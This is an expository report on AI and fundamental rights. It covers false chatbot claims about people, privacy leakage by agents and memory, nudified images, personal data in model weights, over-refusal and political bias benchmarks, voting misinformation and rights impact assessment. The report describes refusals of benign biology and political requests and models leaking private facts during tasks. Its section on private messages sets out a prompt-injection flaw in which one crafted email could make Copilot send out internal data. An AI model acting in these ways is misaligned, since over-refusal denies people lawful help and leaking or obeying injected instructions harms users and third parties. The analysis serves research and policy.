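When a model has little information about a person, it may still answer fluently with details typical of similar people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, and that the smaller o4-mini gave false answers to 48%. OpenAI tested both models without web access, and newer models have long since replaced them. A model that can look someone up should do better, though it can still confuse two people who share a name.

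In the best-known European case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. It argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires personal data to be correct, and that warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not remedy the breach. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer made these claims about him, but noyb said the false data might still be inside the model.

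The true details make the false story more harmful because they tie it to one identifiable man and make it easier to believe. They also make it hard to determine what went wrong. The law professor Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that nobody can reliably separate memorized from invented data without access to the full training set, which may itself contain errors. Pesch also argues that anyone who worries about models leaking personal data should worry even more about false statements.

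A chatbot's false answer about a person may not meet the requirements for defamation. Someone other than the victim usually has to read the statement, and Holmen had asked about himself. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, and Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. In Europe, a claim under the GDPR's accuracy principle looks stronger because it doesn't depend on whether any reader believed the statement.

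False claims from a model are harder to remove than search results. Since the Court of Justice's *Google Spain* ruling in 2014, people can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them, but a model's false claim about a murder has no source page behind it. A developer can block a name from the output, but this also suppresses true statements about that person and about everyone who shares the name.

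### Agents, memory and private messages

An AI assistant that can read a user's mail and files has to decide what to share and with whom. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, sharing is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was first given. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about their depression, but an assistant that mentions it in an email to the patient's employer violates the patient's privacy, even if it had permission to read the file. The assistant's decisions also affect everyone who has written to the user, though they didn't choose the assistant.

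*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models reveal sensitive information when they have access to simulated messages and notes and are asked to do ordinary tasks, such as writing an email. GPT-4 did so in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be appropriate. A developer who tests a model only with questions about privacy may therefore overestimate how well it protects privacy in practice.

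Long-term memory makes the problem worse over time. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models synthetic user profiles with more than a hundred facts each, every one appropriate to share in some tasks but not in others. After one task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. The worst model reached 69%. Models with lower leakage rates tended to leave out information the task required, so a low rate alone doesn't show good judgment.

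An outsider can also cause a disclosure on purpose by hiding an instruction in an email. The model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so the agent may follow the hidden instruction as if the user had written it. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One crafted email could have made the assistant send out a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

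Private messages can also reach the developer. Pesch describes a September 2025 notice in which Meta told users that it does not train its AI on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features. One participant can therefore share what everyone else wrote without the others knowing.

### Sexualized images

Image models can alter a photo of a real person so that the person appears undressed or in a sexual pose. The altered picture shows the person's real face with an invented body, and other people may believe it or enjoy spreading it even if they don't believe it. Such pictures interfere with the person's privacy, data protection rights and reputation. Because the victims are mostly women and girls, making these pictures is also a form of discrimination.

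The harm began well before the newest models. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026, also published as *Unlawful by Design*) describes a Spanish town where someone used an "undressing app" to make and circulate sexual images of more than 30 women and girls. It also cites the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose reports of child sexual abuse material involving AI rose by 1,325% in 2024 but remained a small share of all such reports.

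Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was already part of the social network X, so users didn't have to find it as they did specialized apps. Anyone on X could reply to a woman's photo and ask for a version in a bikini. From late December 2025 users did so in huge numbers, and Grok posted many of the results publicly under the original photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Some of the people depicted may not exist, so the estimate isn't a count of victims, but even a small fraction of it would be a very large number of people.

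X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not change what the model would do. In mid-January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations that month.

In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a ban on nudifying tools and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material, as part of amendments to the AI Act. The vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release whose title calls the measure a ban on "nudifier" apps. The term "nudifier" fits the Spanish case better than Grok, which nobody marketed as a tool for undressing people. For general-purpose models, the important question is how regulators will treat a product that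 can make such images but has another purpose, and which safeguards they will expect.

### Whether a model contains personal data

If a model reproduces someone's phone number, the answer clearly contains personal data. Lawyers disagree about whether the model itself does too. If it does, the GDPR applies to the weights, and people may be able to demand that the developer correct or erase their data in them. A company that only uses the model would also have to consider how the developer obtained the data.

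The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024* in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The opinion rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Information may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, even if it is represented mathematically. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous.

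The Opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, a different company that deploys it should have checked, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer broke the law. If the developer has made the model anonymous and using it involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies and the earlier breach does not affect later use.

Five months before the Opinion, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg had reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Models split words into fragments called tokens and learn how likely one token is to follow another. The paper argues that a model that can write the name "Mia Müller" therefore stores only the pieces "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and the relationships between them, none of which refers to a particular woman. The authority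 added that extracting training data takes so much skill and effort, and may be so clearly illegal, that the law should not count it as a reasonable means of identification. It accepted that the GDPR covers training and a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but concluded that people could not direct claims at the model itself and that a developer's unlawful training would not affect a company that later used the model.

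The authority's argument from tokens is weaker than its argument from effort. Every digital file breaks text into numbers that mean nothing on their own, and what matters is whether the text can be recovered. Experiments have weakened the argument from effort too. Nasr and colleagues extracted training data for about $200, and the Pythia models completed phone numbers without any elaborate attack. The researchers did need large collections of training text to confirm that the output was real, which supports the authority, but a stalker could check a phone number by calling it.

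The Hamburg authority may have changed its mind. Pesch spoke to two people who attended a hearing in Cologne in May 2025, one of them on the plaintiff's side. Both said the Hamburg commissioner abandoned the paper's view in court. The official minutes record that he made a statement but not what he said. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

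Two courts have since reached opposite results on a closely related question in copyright law. On November 4, 2025, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model does not store the pictures it learned from. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained nine German song lyrics, because ChatGPT reproduced them almost word for word in response to simple prompts. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) reports that the Munich judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also holds a simplified version of a song rather than an exact copy. The law firm finds this unconvincing because an MP3 file always plays the same song, while a model's answers vary. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court had considered and rejected that objection. The court reached the same result in 2026 against the music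 generator Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court inferred memorization from matches too long and complex to be chance.

These rulings don't settle the data protection question, because song lyrics appear on many websites and are unusually easy for a model to memorize, while a private person's address may appear only once. A model could therefore contain personal data about a celebrity but not about a private person. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) similarly argues that whether GPT contains information about a person depends on how well known that person is. It nonetheless concludes that the GDPR still applies after training if a person in the data is identifiable.

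The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes the middle position that whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application. This is compatible with *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the Court of Justice held that data stripped of names can be personal data for one party and not for another, depending on whether that party can identify the people concerned. On this approach, the same weights might contain personal data when used for an open chatbot but not when used only to sort invoices. This fits the technical evidence better than saying that models always or never contain personal data, but it gives companies little certainty. The technology lawyer Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's Opinion, and expects national authorities to diverge.

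### Amnesty's case against scraped training data

In a May 2026 briefing, Amnesty International argues that the violation occurs when developers collect training data, before the model produces any output. It assesses whether this collection has a clear legal basis and is proportionate. Developers collect text and images, including personal data, from billions of web pages without the knowledge or consent of the people concerned. Amnesty considers collection on this scale indiscriminate and compares it to the databases of scraped photos used for facial recognition, which it regards as mass surveillance. Because Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance can never be proportionate, it considers generative AI systems built this way unlawful by design, however they behave afterwards. It wants states to prohibit these systems and cites small models trained on selected data as proof that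 developers have a choice.

Two of the developers that Amnesty International criticized had replied by publication. OpenAI said it excludes sources that gather large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information about people. Amnesty International did not verify this and said it would not change the findings. Meta affirmed its commitment to the UN Guiding Principles and sent links to its published reports, but said it had too little time to answer in detail. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI did not respond.

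EU data protection law allows more than Amnesty's argument would. The EDPB accepts that a developer may train a model on personal data without consent, relying on its "legitimate interest", if that interest is lawful, the data are necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. That balance depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* argues that indiscriminate scraping fails this test, partly because hardly anyone who posted online before 2022 could have expected their posts to be used to train a language model.

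The Cologne case is the closest a court has come to answering Amnesty. A consumer organization tried to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the court refused an injunction on May 23, 2025. It found the interference fairly mild and outweighed by Meta's interest, even for people who appear in other users' posts and cannot object, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. The ruling also let Meta use sensitive data, and Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The ruling offers limited support for developers in general because the court decided in urgent proceedings after a brief review. Meta had also announced its plans and let its users opt out, while a company that scrapes the open web has no such relationship with the people whose data it takes.

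Regulators have had difficulty getting a decision on whether training a model on personal data is lawful. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly for training its models without a legal basis. A Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, but PPC Land reports that the judgment was based almost entirely on a procedural point. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

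Amnesty's argument is strongest on consent, since almost nobody whose data a developer scraped had a real chance to refuse. The comparison with facial recognition is less convincing, because a face database exists to identify the people in it, while a developer mostly wants the general patterns in the text. The intrusion depends heavily on how much personal data the developer filters out and how much the model retains. The proposed ban is also oddly narrow, since it covers "standalone" products such as chatbots but not the same kind of model inside a word processor, although the developer would have scraped the same people's data for both.

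## How a model can restrict expression and access to information

A model that refuses to give out a stranger's address protects that person's privacy, but the same caution can affect freedom of expression by keeping people from getting lawful information or help with what they want to say.

Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, as well as the right to hold opinions without interference. Article 11 of the EU Charter protects similar rights. States can limit expression by law when necessary, for example to protect someone's reputation or public order, but they can never coerce anyone into holding or giving up an opinion. Political speech has especially strong protection. The UN committee that monitors the ICCPR considers laws against criticizing the government incompatible with the treaty, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political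 Speech?* (2026) points out.

The freedom to receive information doesn't normally entitle anyone to an answer. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights described it mainly as a ban on governments blocking information that others are willing to share. A chatbot that answers badly has therefore usually provided a poor service rather than violated this freedom. The failure looks more like an interference with freedom of expression if the chatbot stops a person's own words from reaching others, or if the failure depends on the viewpoint or subject in a way the person can't see.

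### False refusals

A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a lawful and harmless request. Post-training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may learn to react to alarming words instead of real danger. Some developers also run a classifier, a separate program that checks each request and can block it regardless of how the model would have answered.

Developers have largely fixed the simplest cases. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder benchmark, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. Both benchmarks are meant to provoke refusals, so ordinary users probably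 see far fewer.

On another difficult benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the refusals came from the classifier, so retraining the model to follow a better specification would not have prevented them.

Biologists have a harder time getting answers, because knowledge that helps cure a disease can also help spread one. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts at three levels of risk. The models refused the benign prompts in 845 of 4,226 trials (20.0%) and gave partial answers in another 18.0%. Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts. One of these models, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of them but only 51.9% of the borderline prompts, so something other than risk must have caused many of its refusals.

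Most false refusals are poor service rather than interference with a fundamental right. A biologist whose harmless question is refused can see the refusal and ask another model or a colleague. Preventing misuse is also a legitimate aim, and any filter that stops some misuse will block some harmless requests, but this is a weak defense for a model that refuses harmless requests more often than doubtful ones. A false refusal comes closer to interference when someone wants help with their own political speech, such as a leaflet or a letter to a newspaper, and closer still if the model would have helped their opponents.

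### Unequal treatment of viewpoints

A model can favor one political side by refusing the other side's requests. It can also answer both sides but add warnings and counterarguments to only one side's answers, which is harder to notice.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic ranged in wording from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotional questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and emotional liberal questions produced the most.

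OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so biased responses could still make up a noticeable share of those about politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 matched pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an argument in favor of Democratic healthcare policy and the other for one in favor of Republican policy. A pair of answers counted as even-handed if both were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases.

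The comparison was not entirely equal. The Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, although when GPT-5 graded a sample, its verdicts on even-handedness matched Sonnet's 92% of the time. However, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

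Independent researchers found much more bias when they examined tone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against 50 pairs of political counterparts, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A grader then looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as omitting context that would help one side. Seven commercial models scored between 25.2% and 47.4% for consistent tone. On Anthropic's published pairs, which mainly test whether a model helps both sides, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90% and Grok 4.3 53%. A model can therefore help both sides equally often while writing more warmly for one.

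Such results depend on which subjects count as counterparts. In one example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a harsh critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered to criticize particular doctrines instead. The treatment is clearly unequal, but a developer might defend it as protection for a minority that faces hostility, which would make the case a conflict between two rights.

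Balance alone is also a poor training target, because a model can achieve it by hedging or refusing on both sides. Phan and colleagues therefore rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-14B, for both balance and helpfulness. After about 1,000 training prompts, its score for consistent tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Part of the lean that researchers measure may arise because models tailor their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) recommends that auditors vary the asker's apparent identity and report how much the result changes.

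### A paired test with 30 refusals against 5

Suppose an auditor sends a model 500 matched pairs of political requests. The model refuses 30 requests from side A and 5 from side B, so the refusal rates are 6% and 1%.

As in a hiring audit, only the pairs with different outcomes are informative. If the refusals never fell in the same pair, there are 35 such pairs, 30 against side A and 5 against side B. If the political side made no difference, each of these pairs would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

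2 × [C(35,0) + C(35,1) + … + C(35,5)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.00002

or about 1 in 45,000. Here C(35,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 35. If the model instead refused both requests in five pairs, the remaining 25 would all go against side A, which is even less likely to happen by chance. In the first case, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points.

So the gap is real for this set of requests if the pairs are independent, but they may not be. If the auditor wrote ten versions of each of 50 requests, all 30 refusals could come from three topics. The auditor would then have found a problem with those topics but could conclude little about side A in general.

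How large the gap looks also depends on whether the auditor compares refusals or answers. The model refuses 6% of side A's requests and 1% of side B's, so it refuses side A six times as often. But it answers 94% of side A's requests and 99% of side B's, a ratio of 0.95, which is well above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule used for hiring. Both comparisons are accurate, so the auditor should publish the number of requests refused and answered for each side.

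The test cannot show which side the model treats wrongly. Perhaps the model should have answered all 35 refused requests, or perhaps it was too lenient with side B. The pairs may also not match as well as the auditor thinks, for instance if side A's requests more often contain an insult or a false claim. The auditor can check this by having people from both political sides read each refused request next to its counterpart, without knowing which one the model refused.

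The counts also don't show the cause, which could be the training data, the raters' preferences or a classifier. They leave out the 470 requests from side A that the model answered, and some of those answers may have been cursory.

### Criticism of governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies on political criticism of leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, including Chile, Japan and the UK, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board asked each model for protest flyers, satirical poems, opinions and violent content, repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

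On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The requests were in English and came from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. Yet Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Other models refused to criticize leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. A user who believed that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the model treated some leaders differently.

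The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause of the gap. Ten places are a small sample, and they differ in much more than their laws, including in how much English-language satire of their leaders is in the models' training data. Caution can also be reasonable, since joining a protest is riskier in Cambodia than in Chile, and the models often mentioned such dangers when they advised against protesting. But danger to protesters hardly explains a refusal to write a limerick for someone in Australia. The models also differed, and The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* names Claude, Llama and DeepSeek among those that drove the gap. It adds that Meta funds the board but had no role in the research.

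The law is a more obvious cause of restrictions in Chinese models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models more than 500 prompts on sensitive political and social issues. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive and often refused to answer. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison. An American agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, but its finding is consistent with the think tank's.

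The censorship can be in the product, the model or both. In January 2025, users watched DeepSeek's app begin to answer questions about forbidden subjects and then delete the text, which suggests a filter outside the model. An integrator that runs the open weights on its own servers avoids such a filter, but not any censorship trained into the model. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove that censorship and released the result as R1 1776, so an integrator with enough skill can reduce it.

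The case for treating an omission as an interference is strongest when a state directs it, because the model then extends that government's censorship to people who live outside its reach. These omissions can also be very hard to notice. A history of Beijing in 1989 that leaves out the killing of protesters may look complete to someone who has never heard of the killings. Developers also face pressure outside authoritarian states. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a US proposal aimed at ideological distortion in models' answers.

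### Moderating other people's posts

Social media companies increasingly use language models to decide which posts break their rules. Wrongly removing a post restricts expression more clearly than a chatbot's refusal does, because it takes down a person's own words, and that person did not choose the model or ask it anything.

Few posts break a platform's rules, so even an accurate model can wrongly remove many that don't. Suppose 1% of ten million posts break the rules, and a model correctly classifies 97% of those posts and 97% of the rest. It removes 97,000 posts that break the rules and 297,000 that don't, so about three out of four removals are wrong. The Oversight Board's classifier reached 97% accuracy on a much easier task, recognizing whether a model had refused. A platform can reduce wrongful removals by acting only when the model is very confident or by sending doubtful posts to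 human reviewers, but it will then miss more posts that break the rules.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Those classifiers are far simpler than today's models, but newer models still associate the dialect with negative traits, so a platform should test for this bias before it lets a model remove posts.

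Platforms can usually set stricter rules than the law, and removing a post under those rules doesn't necessarily violate fundamental rights. A mistaken removal is harder to justify because it doesn't serve the rule. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal, and it requires most platforms to handle complaints. These requirements help only if the platform can explain what the model did.

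### Answers about voting

Article 25 of the ICCPR protects the right to vote. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong registration deadline, they may miss it and be unable to vote, and they can't recover that vote after the election. This can happen even though the chatbot isn't suppressing anything and such an error would normally be considered poor service.

Before the US midterms in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with questions taken from popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the nonprofit's founder (Gardner, 2026), reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about which day to vote. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such errors,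 compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR reported the companies' replies in November. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results through the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of test questions about the midterms and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Claude's website also shows a banner that directs voters to a nonpartisan information service. But the test measured only whether the models searched, and a model that searches can still find an old page or leave out an exception.

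*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, also tested this. It collected 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten US states in June 2026. For ordinary voter questions in English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were unclear or omitted something important. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The models were much better at rejecting conspiracy theories. When a question contained a false or misleading claim about election fraud, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time.

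These figures are probably worse than the national average, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. They also sent each question only once, and they reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which Anthropic objected to in the other test.

Error rates vary widely with the questions and the definition of an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers. The British think tank Demos found misinformation in responses to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including false claims that voters needed ID, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. Sending voters to the official source would be a simpler safeguard, but the States United Democracy Center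 found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed them to their state's election website less than half the time.

Questions in Spanish got worse answers than questions in English in both of the larger US tests. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. In the test that Gardner describes, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A gap this large could also amount to indirect discrimination, even if none of the mistakes is intentional.

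### Persuasion and uniform opinions

The right to hold opinions protects people against coercion, and persuasion is a normal part of politics, so a model can change someone's mind without interfering with that right. Covert influence is harder to classify, because people can't resist or question an influence they don't know about.

The largest experiments so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested deliberate persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive methods filled the conversation with factual claims but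 made those claims less accurate. A persuasive model can therefore harm access to information even when its user feels well informed.

A model can influence people's opinions without being instructed to. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 American voters by Potter and colleagues. Short conversations with models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters, although the researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants whose writing assistant secretly favored one answer expressed that view more often in their texts and, to a lesser degree, in a survey afterwards.

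These studies measured opinions soon after a single session, and they recorded stated preferences rather than votes. Still, they show that a slant in a model's answers can affect what people think, which makes the viewpoint tests more important. An influence like the one in the writing experiment is closest to an interference with the user's rights if a developer or deployer chose it and hid it. An accidental slant is closer to a defect, though it may affect the user in the same way.

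Evidence that models make opinions more uniform is thinner. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave story ideas from a model to some of about 300 writers. Readers rated these writers' stories higher than those written without help, but the stories were also more alike. The same could happen to political arguments if millions of people start from similar drafts, but a study of short stories is weak evidence for that. Even if it did happen, no single user would have a complaint, since each would have received a good draft.

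### Other sources and gatekeepers

One view is that a model's refusal doesn't silence anyone while other sources exist. Someone who can't get a protest flyer from one model can ask another, search the web or write it themselves. A newspaper doesn't censor people by declining to print their letters, and a developer may claim a similar freedom to decide what its model will write. Competition also seems to help. The Future of Free Speech found that models refused controversial requests less often in 2025 than in 2024, and the models in the Oversight Board's test differed enough that someone refused by one might well have succeeded with another.

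The opposing view is that many people now get information through a few models. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. A traditional search engine gives users a list of sources to compare, while a chatbot gives them one coherent answer. The paper also cites research showing that Google users are about half as likely to click on a link when they see an AI summary. Because integrators build the same model into many products, people who switch products may get the same refusal.

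The first view is convincing for open refusals when people have a real choice of tools. A student who can use only the school's assistant has less choice. The view is much less convincing for slanted or incomplete answers, because people look for another source only if they know that something is missing. The Future of Free Speech found that outright refusals have become rare, but it saw modest evidence that models instead add arguments against the view a user asked them to present. If a developer replaces refusals with weakened answers and doesn't tell users, its model will do better on a refusal benchmark, but users will no longer know to look elsewhere.

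## Measuring how severe and how widespread an infringement is

A 6% refusal rate or a leak in one answer per thousand can be minor or serious, depending on what the affected people lose, how many there are and whether anyone can undo the harm. A fundamental rights impact assessment is a structured way to answer these questions for each right that an AI system may affect.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, prepared it for the European Commission's research directorate in May 2026 to advise researchers seeking EU funding for projects that use AI. The document "does not constitute official EU guidance" and cannot create new obligations. The official template for deployers of high-risk systems is still a draft, open for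 comment until January 15, 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

### Four levels for each right

The assessor first works out what the system is for, whom it may affect and which rights are at stake, then rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely harm is, how many people it might affect, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to repair (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

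The earlier article *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) explains how the factors fit together. Likelihood depends on probability and exposure (the share of the people concerned whom the harm could reach). Severity depends on gravity and effort (how hard it would be for people to overcome the harm). The assessor gives each factor one of four levels and combines them using four-by-four tables. The last table combines likelihood with severity to give the level of risk for the right being assessed.

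Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives voters the wrong registration deadline. Testers can estimate the probability of a wrong answer, and usage records can show how many voters ask. The gravity is high because someone may lose the chance to vote. The effort needed to repair the harm depends on when someone notices the error. Two months before the deadline, a corrected answer may be enough, but after the election nobody can restore a lost vote. The effort could therefore rise from low to very high within a few weeks.

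Mantelero measures exposure as a share of a population because fixed ranges, such as "fewer than 1,000 people", can mislead. Three hundred people are a negligible part of a country but may be everyone who speaks a particular language in one town.

A high rating mainly indicates how strong the justification for an interference would have to be and which problem to fix first. It does not establish a violation, since the law may still justify the interference.

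Mantelero also led the development of a similar model in Catalonia, which the region's data protection officers tested. It includes a template and four use cases, according to the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025). An award entry is not neutral evidence. Use cases from a method's own developers show only that people can complete the assessment, not whether two independent teams would give the same system the same ratings, which is probably the biggest uncertainty about any method of this kind.

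### Why the ratings stay separate

Mantelero does not average the ratings across rights or combine them in any other way, because less harm to one right does not compensate for more harm to another, and the people harmed are often different. For example, if a hiring tool leaks applicants' medical histories, the fact that it has no effect on freedom of religion does not make the leak acceptable.

Averaging scores across rights would hide a serious effect on one of them. Suppose an assessor scores the levels from 1 to 4 and gives a tool a 4 for privacy and a 1 for each of four other rights. The average is 1.6, between low and medium. If the assessor adds five more rights that the tool barely affects, the average falls to 1.3, so a company could improve its score by assessing more irrelevant rights.

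The numbers would also be arbitrary. "Very high" is worse than "high", but nothing establishes that the gap between them equals the gap between "low" and "medium". Suppose tool A is rated high on two rights, and tool B is rated very high on one and low on the other. If the four levels are scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, A averages 3 and B averages 2.5, so A looks worse. If they are scored 1, 2, 4 and 10, which keeps the same order, A averages 4 and B averages 5.5, so B looks worse.

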